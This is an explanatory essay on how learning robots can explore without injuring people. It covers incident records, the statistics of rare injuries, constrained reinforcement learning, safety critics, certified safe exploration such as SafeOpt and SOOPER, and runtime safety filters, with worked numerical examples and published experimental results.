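A robot's exploration could already have injured someone without anyone being able to tell from the records. In February 2019, an American worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record's entry, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, is based on a single document from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and doesn't give the robot's maker, location or software version. There is no reason to think that this arm was learning, but the entry could have read the same if it had been trying a new movement.

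By comparison, when NHTSA questioned Waymo about the school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it demanded the software version at the time of each incident, in enough detail to capture every update. It also demanded a dated description of each related change to the system made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. With records like these, an investigator could find out whether a robot's policy had changed shortly before the robot hurt someone. In a fleet that updates every few minutes, each robot would have to log its version automatically.

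NHTSA also wanted to know how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without this measure of exposure, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. The public figures for humanoids are mostly counts of machines. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026. Shipment counts don't show how many hours the robots work, how close people stand or whether the policies are learning. Close contact may still be rare. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) treated the September launch of a humanoid designed to work near people as a milestone for the industry.

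Near misses mostly go unreported. Gruendel alleges that Figure AI had no formal system for reporting incidents when he joined, and that he later worried nobody was tracking near misses. The refrigerator incident became public only because he sued. Incident databases can't fill this gap because they depend on what becomes public, so their counts partly reflect lawsuits and popular videos. They may also mix allegations with established facts. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), for example, is an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary of Gruendel's claims.

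Even with perfect reporting, an absence of injuries would be weak evidence while robots have explored for so few hours. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no injuries) = e^(−λT)

If injuries happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So after T hours without an injury, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T. The 96-robot run totaled roughly 450 robot-hours. Even if nobody was hurt, that result would be compatible with one injury every 150 hours, or about one every 19 working days for a single robot on eight-hour shifts.

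A fleet would need three million hours without an injury to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one injury per million hours. This would take 65 robots more than five years, working day and night. A learning fleet would have replaced its policy many thousands of times by then, so most of those hours would be evidence about policies no longer in use.

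## Can a robot learn to respect limits while it explores?

A robot can learn to violate its limits less often while it explores, but it learns mostly from violations, either its own or ones people staged for it. Unlike the fleet systems described earlier, the methods in this section count violations during training and respond by changing the policy or overriding individual actions. In recent experiments on real robots, the best of these methods cut violations by roughly three-quarters, but none eliminated them.

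### Putting a price on violations

Let J_R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected cost and d the limit on that cost. The *Lagrangian method* folds the limit into the goal:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is called the Lagrange multiplier, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. Once λ is fixed, the robot can use ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward at each step instead of r.

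The harder part is finding the right price. Kushwaha and colleagues derive it from the highest value that L can reach at a given λ, which they call g(λ). For any policy within the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the reward. It follows that g(λ) can never be lower than the best reward the limit allows, and the learner looks for the λ that brings g(λ) down as far as possible. The slope of g is d − J_C, so moving downhill in steps of size α gives

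λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

The price rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

Suppose the warehouse arm can choose between only two policies. A fast one earns 10 per episode with 0.4 expected violations, and a slow one earns 6 with 0.05. The limit is 0.1. The fast policy breaks the limit and the slow one leaves half of it unused, so the best solution is to mix them, using the fast policy in a fraction p of episodes:

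0.4p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.1, which gives p = 1/7

The mixture earns 10/7 + 36/7, or about 6.57 per episode. The right penalty per violation, λ, makes the two policies equally attractive, so 10 − 0.4λ = 6 − 0.05λ, and λ is about 11.4. One violation then subtracts more than the fast policy earns in a whole episode. The maker can also use λ to estimate how much reward a slightly tighter limit would sacrifice. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 would lower the reward by about 0.11 per episode.

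Over 1,000 episodes, this optimal solution produces 100 expected violations, about 57 from the 143 fast episodes and 43 from the 857 slow ones. The slow policy alone would have produced 50, so the extra reward comes with another 50 violations. If each violation counts as one, the calculation is the same whether they are dented boxes or bruised hands, and whether or not they all happen to the same worker.

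If a maker responded by setting the limit at 0.001, λ would rise forever without bringing the arm within its limit, because no mixture of these two policies gets below 0.05. The arm would first have to explore to find a safer policy.

### Why the price arrives late

In practice the learner has to find the right λ by trial and error. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the learner updates λ after every ten episodes. Until λ passes 11.4, the arm uses the fast policy and each update adds 0.3 to λ, so passing 11.4 takes 39 updates. By then the arm has run 390 episodes with 156 expected violations, four times what the limit allows for that many episodes.

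The arm now switches to the slow policy, and λ falls by 0.05 per update. After six updates, λ drops below 11.4 and the arm goes back to the fast policy for one round. Then the cycle repeats. The average over each cycle is exactly 0.1, but every seventh round runs at four times the limit.

A neural network changes more gradually than this arm, which makes the swings worse. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that λ adds up past excesses over the limit, so it keeps rising until violations fall back to the limit. λ is then at its highest, which makes the policy too cautious. It then falls for too long, and the policy exceeds the limit again. The paper also notes that proofs of convergence rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. This leaves time for many versions of the policy to violate the limit before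 the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy comes from control engineering:

λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (present excess) + K_D × (how fast the excess is growing)

The second term reacts immediately, and the third reacts early to a rise in violations. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, this approach damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. A later paper, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), presents a controller that includes both earlier update rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate penalty weight for each state, so that training could penalize the arm more for squeezing hard near a person than near a shelf. The evidence for both comes from simulation.

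*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every version of the policy near the limit. At each update, the learner looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

J_C(current policy) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

distance from the current policy ≤ δ

The second condition is needed because data from the current policy does not reliably predict how a very different policy will behave. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the prediction error for nearby policies, which gives a near-guarantee for each version. If the warehouse arm started from the slow policy, it would speed up in small steps and stop speeding up at about 0.1 violations per episode, without the long run of fast episodes at the start. The near-guarantee still applies to an average, though, and it helps little at first if the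 starting policy is already over the limit. The method is also slower to compute. Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a comparison on Safety Gym.

Robots in the field face a further difficulty because they usually start from a policy that already works. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used several methods to fine-tune the same pre-trained policy on a simulated task, which was to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. The average return afterwards was 156 with constrained policy optimisation, 421 with a Lagrangian method and 4,594 with their own method. They suspect that the constrained objectives pull the policy away from what it learned in pre-training. They were comparing their own method with its rivals, but they say they tuned the older methods carefully, and the gap is very large.

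### Counting the worst cases

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Suppose one grip always presses with 20 newtons, while another presses with 15 newtons in 95% of trials and 115 newtons in the other 5%. Both average 20 newtons, but only the second is likely to hurt someone.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst cases. For the worst 5% of trials, it is 20 newtons for the first grip and 115 for the second. With Z for the force and β = 0.95, a learner can calculate it as

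CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, Z − η)] / (1 − β)

The best η is the force at which the worst cases begin. For the second grip, η is 15 newtons and the average excess over η is 5 newtons, so the result is 15 + 5/0.05 = 115 newtons.

A limit on CVaR can rule out policies that a limit on the average would allow. If each episode of the fast-and-slow example contains at most one violation, the mixture has a violation in 10% of episodes, so its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is 1. The slow policy's CVaR is 0.5. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would therefore permit the slow policy but rule out every mixture.

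The drawback is that nearly all the information comes from rare events. To estimate the worst 5% of outcomes, the robot learns mainly from one trial in 20, and for the worst 0.1%, from one in 1,000. The estimate also leaves out any accident that has never happened.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

Pricing changes what the policy will do in future, but it doesn't stop the dangerous action the arm is about to take. For that, the robot needs a prediction. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the risk of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s. Its training rule is

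Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if a violation has occurred and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This rule passes risk back from a violation to the steps that led to it, multiplying it by γ_risk at each step. With γ_risk at 0.65, a certain violation five steps away gets a score of about 0.12. A larger γ_risk gives earlier warning. But *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) found on simulated navigation tasks that if γ_risk is too large, high risk spreads over so much of the map that the critic's scores barely differ between safe and unsafe places.

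Recovery RL gives the robot two policies. The *task policy* learns only to maximize reward and proposes each action. If the critic's score for that action exceeds a threshold, the *recovery policy*, which learns only to lower the risk, acts instead. The task policy then trains on the action it proposed, paired with the outcome of the action the robot took. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed a simulated task of pulling out a block, presumably because it never learned that the recovery policy would override certain proposals.

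The critic needs failures to learn from, because if its data contains none, every label is zero and it will predict zero risk everywhere. Violations cluster early in training partly for this reason, and also because the penalty for them starts low and a new policy is clumsy. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained the critic beforehand on failures they staged, for instance by driving the robot towards the nearest obstacle. Performance was much poorer without this pretraining.

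Training a critic on staged failures can require many of them. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) discarded safe samples from a simulated navigation task until violations made up at least 5% of the data, which meant 5,000 violations in 100,000 samples. They say the critic could not learn what was unsafe from fewer. An earlier project from the same laboratory, also in simulation, needed only 185 violations in about 40,000 samples. A warehouse could stage 185 failures that crush boxes, but not failures that crush people's hands.

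A good prediction may also come too late. In most of the tasks that Thananjeyan and colleagues examined, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the robot still couldn't avoid it. They find this encouraging because the robot could use the same warning to call a person for help, although that would help only with failures that develop slowly.

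### Learning how hard to push

A robot that pushes, grips or inserts things has to make contact, so its limits must apply to force. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends limits on how large a force is, how quickly it rises and how much push it delivers in total, with stricter values for fragile surfaces. Such limits are hard to learn because forces jump at the moment of contact. A finger one millimetre from a box exerts no force on it, but may press hard after moving a millimetre further. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) cites these sudden changes and uncertain friction as reasons why safe reinforcement learning often works less well in contact tasks.

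One answer is to let the robot learn how stiff to be. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to push a peg through a maze by touch alone, a task similar to laying cable inside a wall. Any contact force above a threshold counted as a violation. At each step, the policy chose a movement of up to three centimetres in each direction and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a three-centimetre movement, the spring-like controller pushes with about 9 newtons at the softest setting and 30 at the stiffest.

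An arm fixed at the softest setting had the fewest violations, but it got stuck behind loose obstacles. The arm that learned its own stiffness became stiff in the direction of travel and stayed soft sideways. Early episodes ended in violations, but the final policy completed 100 simulated test runs without one. On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, the policy got through the maze in four of five attempts. After more simulated training with noisy sensor readings, it succeeded in all six attempts. The real arm was no longer learning, so these runs show that the learned caution carried over to hardware but don't test whether an arm could learn it there safely.

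An action that looks safe when the policy chooses it can become dangerous partway through if the arm drifts or an object moves. Bresa's critic runs inside the fast control loop and can interrupt a movement already under way. This would be useful for policies like the one in *Learning while Deploying*, which commits to a full second of motion at a time.

### Results on real robots

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports the clearest recent hardware test of exploration. A Franka arm learned to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. The researchers trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and counted unsafe events throughout, defined as the arm pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the board.

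Without protection, the arm averaged 56 unsafe events per session. A fixed penalty for each violation reduced this to 37, a recovery policy with an ordinary safety critic to 35, and SEVI to 15. SEVI also learned the task best, with 83% success in the final tests compared with 71% for the unprotected learner, so in this case avoiding unsafe events did not slow learning.

SEVI's critic estimates the risk and how much evidence supports each prediction. An ordinary critic can give a low risk score to a situation unlike anything in its data, so SEVI hands control to the recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. When the researchers switched off the uncertainty test, unsafe events rose to 32 per session.

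Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the difference is large compared with the variation between sessions. The remaining risk is still substantial, at 15 events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. That count leaves out the failures the researchers recorded beforehand to prepare the critic. When they rearranged the cables and added unfamiliar objects, as happens all the time in a workplace, the critic caught only 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82%.

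Li and colleagues tested a similar combination on a Franka arm, with a critic that uses a learned model to predict the next few steps. In three separate tasks, the arm had to push a supposedly fragile object around a wall, avoid a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Over 50 training episodes per task, it had on average 73.1% fewer failures that needed a person to step in than the same kind of learner without protection. Preparation took 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task, part of it spent deliberately steering the arm into failures.

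In an earlier test, Thananjeyan and colleagues had a surgical research robot use camera images to guide the tip of its instrument to within two millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. In three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Unlike the USB experiment, this comparison included a Lagrangian learner. But successes per violation is an odd measure of safety, because a robot that doubles both its successes and its violations keeps the same score.

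These figures don't show which method is safest overall, because the experiments used different tasks and counted different things as violations. Zhang, Dai and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the approaches to safety on the same contact task under matched conditions.

### Which limits can a robot learn this way?

The main argument for these methods is that they need very little prior knowledge. Methods that guarantee no violations generally require a model of the robot and its surroundings. A safety critic needs only examples labeled by outcome, such as whether a stack of blocks fell over. It can learn from camera images even when nobody could write the rule as an equation.

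Methods for learning to respect limits also work with large policies. *SafeDojo* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with separate rewards and costs inside a learned simulation, then tested it on five real tasks with Franka arms. The model completed the task in 76% of trials and completed it safely in 70%, though the number of trials was modest. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) instead adds adjustable stiffness to existing vision-language-action models.

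When damage is cheap and reversible, a limit on the average may be what a maker wants. If each crushed box costs five dollars, 100 crushed boxes in 1,000 episodes cost 500 dollars. The maker can treat the early cluster of violations as a start-up cost and decide whether faster learning is worth it.

None of this reasoning applies to injuries. Faster deliveries can't make up for a worker's lost fingers, and the critic would need examples of the accidents it is supposed to prevent. Training with limits also doesn't ensure that a real robot will keep to them. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a real humanoid running a policy trained with safe reinforcement learning crossed its limits about ten times per second. A separate safety filter cut this to 0.8 times per second.

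Papers on these methods don't present them as complete protection. *SafeExplorer* (2026), whose method made a simulated four-legged robot fall less during training, states that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

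## Can a robot explore without ever crossing a limit?

A robot can explore without crossing a limit only if its designers know something about that limit before the first trial. They need to know at least one safe way of acting, and they need a rule for judging from the actions the robot has tried whether untried ones are safe. Several algorithms use this knowledge to guarantee, usually with high probability, that the robot will stay within the limit, but the guarantee fails if the knowledge is wrong.

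### Why the first trial needs prior knowledge

Suppose the warehouse arm can choose among 30 grip forces, and nobody knows which of them crush a box. Its first trial could then cross the limit. Now suppose the designers know that 10 newtons is safe. Without a rule linking 10 newtons to 11, the arm cannot infer that 11 is also safe, so it can only keep using 10.

If we assume nothing in advance, a robot cannot explore and be sure of never crossing a limit. A better algorithm would not help, because the robot could find out whether an action is dangerous only by taking it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the problem "clearly a hopeless task" without any assumptions, and As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, call it "ill-posed".

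Designers usually start from a setting or policy that they know to be safe, even if it does the task badly. They then assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar results, and set a maximum rate at which results can change as actions change. When actions have lasting effects, they may instead assume that the error in their model of the robot is within a known bound. Many robots also need a way to return from the places they explore, because they can get stuck even where nothing is dangerous.

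### Widening a safe range

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, looks for a machine's best setting and tries only settings that it can certify as safe. In a simplified example, a robot can exactly measure the safety margin of any grip force it tries, and a margin of zero is the limit. At 10 newtons the margin is 1.0, and the designers assume that it changes by at most 0.2 per newton. In the worst case it reaches zero 5 newtons away, so every force from 5 to 15 newtons is safe.

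The arm then tries 14 newtons and measures a margin of 0.6. At a worst-case loss of 0.2 per newton, that margin allows 3 more newtons, so the safe range now extends to 17 newtons. The range grew because the measured margin exceeded the worst-case margin of 0.2 at 14 newtons.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process* to them. This is a statistical model that gives each setting x a predicted margin μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings the robot has tried and larger further away. From these, SafeOpt calculates two bounds:

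lower(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x)

upper(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x)

A larger β makes the bounds wider and the algorithm more cautious. Each round then has four steps:

1. Certify any setting x′ for which lower(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ 0, where x is a setting already certified and L is the assumed maximum rate of change (0.2 in the example).
2. Pick out the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best.
3. Pick out the certified settings that could extend the safe range if their true margin were as high as the upper bound.
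4. Of all the settings picked out, try the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and update the model.

If the measurement at 14 newtons were accurate only to within 0.1, the lower bound would be 0.5 and the range would end at 16.5 newtons instead of 17.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with at least a chosen probability, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe. They also prove that it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. For example, some machines shake badly at one middle speed and run smoothly above it. If the shaking crosses the limit, SafeOpt will never try the higher speeds.

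The proof also depends on L being high enough. If the true rate in the grip example were 0.5 per newton, the margin at 15 newtons could be 1.0 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, far over the limit, although the arm had certified 15 newtons as safe. The arm could not have detected the error from its trial at 14 newtons, because the margin fell by only 0.1 per newton between 10 and 14 newtons, which is consistent with either value of L.

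### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The algorithm adjusted two numbers in the drone's controller that set how strongly it responded to its position error and its speed.

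The researchers gave the algorithm 10,000 combinations of these numbers to choose from, including some that would certainly have caused a crash. The drone started from a stable combination that performed poorly. After 30 trials, the algorithm found the best combination without trying any that fell below the safety threshold. A standard optimiser would have started with an unstable combination, because the model was most uncertain about it.

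In this experiment, safety meant keeping the performance score at or above a threshold close to the starting controller's score. An unstable drone scores badly, so the threshold is a sensible way to avoid crashes caused by instability. But it would not stop a drone that flies well from hitting someone who walks into its path.

The experiment is also a weaker test of the proof than it may seem. In the theorem that Sui and colleagues prove, the caution parameter is

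β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how complicated the unknown function can be, t is the trial number and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The term γ measures how much the trials can reveal, and for the drone's settings it is roughly 1 after ten trials. With δ at 5%, the bounds for the tenth trial would lie more than 200 standard deviations from the prediction, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues used two. With the theorem's bounds, the drone would almost certainly have been stuck with its starting controller. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 30 safe trials, which are evidence for a practical rule it inspired.

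### Safe places with no way out

A robot's movements, unlike the arm's choice of grip force for each box, affect what it can do next, so a series of safe steps can lead into a trap. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a robot should explore only where it can probably get home again. They give the example of skiing into a valley that has no lift. Every metre of the slope may be easy, but the skier can't get back up. Similarly, the warehouse arm might reach gently behind some boxes that then settle against its wrist. It isn't pressing too hard on anything, but it can't pull out without crushing something.

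Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of whole policies. A list of safe places and actions would therefore not be enough to make exploration safe. A robot might cross a weak floor panel once with little risk, but if it crosses the panel all day, the panel will eventually break.

The robot also needs to know which way back will work, not just that one exists. Suppose two ramps lead out of a pit, one of them will collapse, and the robot can't tell which. A way out certainly exists, but any plan the robot makes has a 50% chance of failing.

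Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead. For example, a door might be either permanently locked or permanently open, with equal probability. A model that averages the two cases represents a door that opens on half of all attempts, so it predicts that a robot that keeps trying will always get through. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being trapped.

Moldovan and Abbeel first calculate a policy for returning home and a cautious estimate of its chance of success from each state. They then look for the exploration policy that learns the most while keeping the overall chance of return above a chosen level. They must repeat the calculation after every step because each observation changes the estimates. The method worked in simulated grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares.

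*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this requirement with SafeOpt's certification method. In its main test, a rover explored an unknown map, taking only actions the algorithm had certified as safe and keeping a way back. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states, in which each action always has the same result.

### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

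*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from a safe policy instead of a safe setting. This conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, does the task poorly but safely. The robot tries to find a better policy and falls back on the conservative one when an action looks too risky.

To judge the risk, the robot learns a model of how its actions change its state. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is high wherever their predictions disagree. Before the robot takes an action a in state s at step t, it calculates

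Φ = cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a)

γ is again the discount factor. Q is the predicted cost of taking this action and then following the conservative policy, plus a penalty for uncertainty along the way. If Φ is below the episode's budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the conservative policy's action.

Suppose the budget is 1, and the robot has already used 0.3 and is predicted to use another 0.4. If we ignore discounting, adding a margin of 0.2 for uncertainty brings the total to 0.9, so the robot goes ahead. In a less familiar place the margin might be 0.4, raising the total to 1.1, so the conservative policy would take over.

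This pessimism applies to the real robot. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm and it gets a bonus for entering uncertain states. A simulated run ends when the conservative policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from that point. This rewards the new policy for finding better routes that don't trigger a takeover. As real data improves the model, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and the robot can take actions it previously had to avoid.

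### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. This guarantee is much stronger than one that holds only by the end of training. But it limits only the average cost, so it still allows occasional collisions.

Setting the budget to zero would not fix this. Costs and uncertainty charges are never negative, so Φ could never be below zero, and the robot would follow the conservative policy forever.

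A second theorem concerns *regret*, the total reward the robot gives up compared with the best policy that stays within the budget. Over N episodes, the regret is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough to ignore, the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. This matters for a robot that has to do useful work while it learns. Some earlier guarantees covered only the final policy and allowed very poor performance until then.

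The proofs assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, although Wendl and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed. They also assume that the designers know how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and how complicated the dynamics can be.

The assumption about the conservative policy is probably the hardest to meet. The policy's expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. A policy that drives carefully along a familiar route would fail this test if it couldn't recover from a skid that the exploring policy had started.

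### The race car

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that updated its controls 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and position readings. Its conservative policy came from a physics simulator. In five separate training runs, the car reached about twice the reward of that policy, and its average measured safety penalty stayed within the allowed limit throughout.

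Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a conservative policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving data. The car again improved while staying within its budget. These results are good evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with imperfect measurements, but five runs on one course reveal little about rare failures.

In a simulated navigation task, a hand-written rule that braked kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with the learned conservative policy, presumably because braking doesn't bring it closer to the goal. A good fallback policy therefore helps the robot explore as well as protecting it.

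### Other ways to supply the missing knowledge

ActSafe, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, separates exploration from the task. In the first stage, the robot looks for policies that are safe according to every plausible model, and runs the one whose results are most uncertain. This improves the model, so the robot can certify more policies as safe. In the second stage, it looks for the certified policy with the highest reward. ActSafe's proven safety guarantee is much the same as SOOPER's, but the robot may do no useful work during the first stage.

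In simulated tests with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored uncertainty incurred costs but also reached higher rewards. For simulated tasks with camera images, As and colleagues gave the robot a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. At the race car's 60 steps per second, that would be almost an hour of unprotected driving. After the warm-up, ActSafe still violated its limits, but much less than other methods did.

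Another approach is to improve the fallback. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start with simple hand-designed controllers that can each keep a machine inside a small safe region forever. A state outside these regions is also safe if one of the controllers can bring the machine back within a set time without crossing a limit. Their method, RLBUS, trains a neural network as an extra backup controller that can bring the machine back from further away. It applies the result through a barrier function, a type of safety filter.

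Even a badly trained network does no harm in this scheme, because the program calculates where the network would take the machine before relying on it. In a simulated pendulum test, the best position at first lay outside the region from which the pendulum could safely return. After 100 episodes of training, the region had grown to include that position, and the pendulum had never crossed a limit. But the calculation needs an exact model of the machine with no random disturbances, which isn't available for a warehouse arm holding an unfamiliar box. The pendulum is also a simple test case, because its state consists of only two numbers.

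*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) goes further and lets the robot collect data only with a policy assumed to be safe. This policy can be mediocre, but it has to vary its actions so that there is something to learn from. The learner then shifts probability towards the actions that worked best, using the same formula as *Learning while Deploying* but with the safe policy as the reference.

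To make the mathematics work, the method first gives every action a small extra probability, so the finished policy could choose an action that the safe policy never would. The safety assumption covers only the policy that collected the data, but a robot that keeps learning has to run the finished policy at some point.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states in practice. They tested it on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid game, and on a simulated pole on a cart. The method often matched or beat others, but it became too cautious and performed poorly when its estimate of the safe policy was imperfect. It may be useful when a maker already has a safe policy that varies enough to learn from, but it doesn't help find one.

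### Who supplies the constants?

Someone has to set L before SafeOpt's first trial. Experiments can prove that L is too low, by finding a steeper change, but they can't prove that it is high enough. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls this kind of number "an additional critical hyperparameter", meaning a crucial setting that engineers have to choose.

Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L, but they still had to choose how far apart two controllers must be before their performance differs substantially. They point out that engineers can usually choose cautious values, though this requires more trials. In the grip example, assuming a rate of 0.5 per newton instead of 0.2 would shrink the first safe range from 5–15 newtons to 8–12.

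Engineers can sometimes get a defensible number from physics. With a spring-like controller, for example, the stiffness setting determines how much the force rises with each extra millimetre of push. The force rises much more steeply when the arm is stiffly controlled.

The versions that use neural networks need judgement too. In SOOPER, someone has to decide how heavily to penalise uncertainty. The theorem gives a formula for the penalty, but it relies on constants that nobody knows for a real neural network. In simulation, a larger penalty made the robot stay within its limits more reliably. On a real robot, the maker might learn that the penalty was too small only when the robot exceeded its budget.

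### When the robot or its surroundings change

SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate. After each trial, it keeps only the part of a setting's predicted range that overlaps all its earlier ranges, so the ranges can only narrow and the set of certified settings can only grow. This makes sense only if the machine stays the same. If SafeOpt has certified a gentle grip for a robot arm, it will still treat that grip as safe after the arm's pads have worn smooth. A heavier payload could suddenly cause the same error, as could a newly polished floor for a wheeled robot.

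New measurements could contradict the old ones so strongly that the ranges no longer overlap. That would be a useful warning, but the published algorithm has no step for responding to it.

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER also combine evidence from all episodes in this way, so they too assume the dynamics don't change. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in simulations whose physics differed from that of the simulation used to train the conservative policy. They also tested it with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. The robots stayed within their budgets in both cases. But the differences in physics were fixed and the errors were random throughout, so these tests don't show what would happen if a part wore out halfway through learning.

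One remedy is to let certificates expire. If engineers could show that wear lowers the margin by at most 0.05 a week, the margin of 0.6 measured at 14 newtons would count as only 0.4 after four weeks and would certify forces up to 16 newtons instead of 17. After 12 weeks it would certify nothing, and the arm would have to repeat the trial. The engineers would need to know one more constant, the maximum rate of wear, and a sudden change such as a spill would still invalidate the guarantee.

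### From two settings to a camera

Methods that keep an explicit list of safe policies work only for policies with a few adjustable numbers, according to As and colleagues. The drone experiment used a grid of about 100 values for each of two numbers. An equally fine grid for six numbers would have about a trillion combinations, and a neural network that processes camera images can have billions of adjustable numbers.

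Methods that learn a model of the robot can handle larger policies, but the evidence with cameras comes from simulation. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with small greyscale images on one simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart. It stayed within its budget and performed almost as well as possible. Neither ActSafe nor SOOPER has a published test in which a camera-driven policy learned on a real robot.

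Camera images also make it harder to justify the uncertainty estimate that the guarantee depends on. Several neural networks trained on the same pictures can agree and all be wrong about something unfamiliar, such as a gloved hand that is the same colour as a box. The critic in the USB-insertion experiment estimated its own uncertainty, but it still became much less reliable when the scene changed.

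The proofs for SOOPER and ActSafe assume that disturbances are random and independent from one moment to the next, but people near the robot can violate that assumption. A worker who starts reaching for a box will usually keep reaching, so the errors in the robot's predictions will all point the same way. Neither the drone nor the race car faced this kind of disturbance.

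## Can a separate safety filter protect people from a learning policy?

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that would take the robot out of the safe set. It can protect people even from an untested policy if the filter's model of the robot is accurate and its sensors detect the people. The filter can stay the same while the policy changes thousands of times.

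### Propose, check, replace

The learned policy proposes an action, a checker predicts its result, and a fallback controller takes over if that result would be unacceptable. Engineers write and test the checker and the fallback by ordinary methods, so they don't have to trust the policy. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, described in a 1996 technical report from Carnegie Mellon University. The fallback in such designs often only brakes, and Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) note in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* that it usually does the task less efficiently.

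Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot is driving towards a person who is standing 1.5 metres away. It must stay at least 0.5 metres from the person, so it has one metre in which to stop. A robot with speed v that brakes at a rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At a distance d, the highest safe speed is therefore

v_max = √(2a(d − 0.5))

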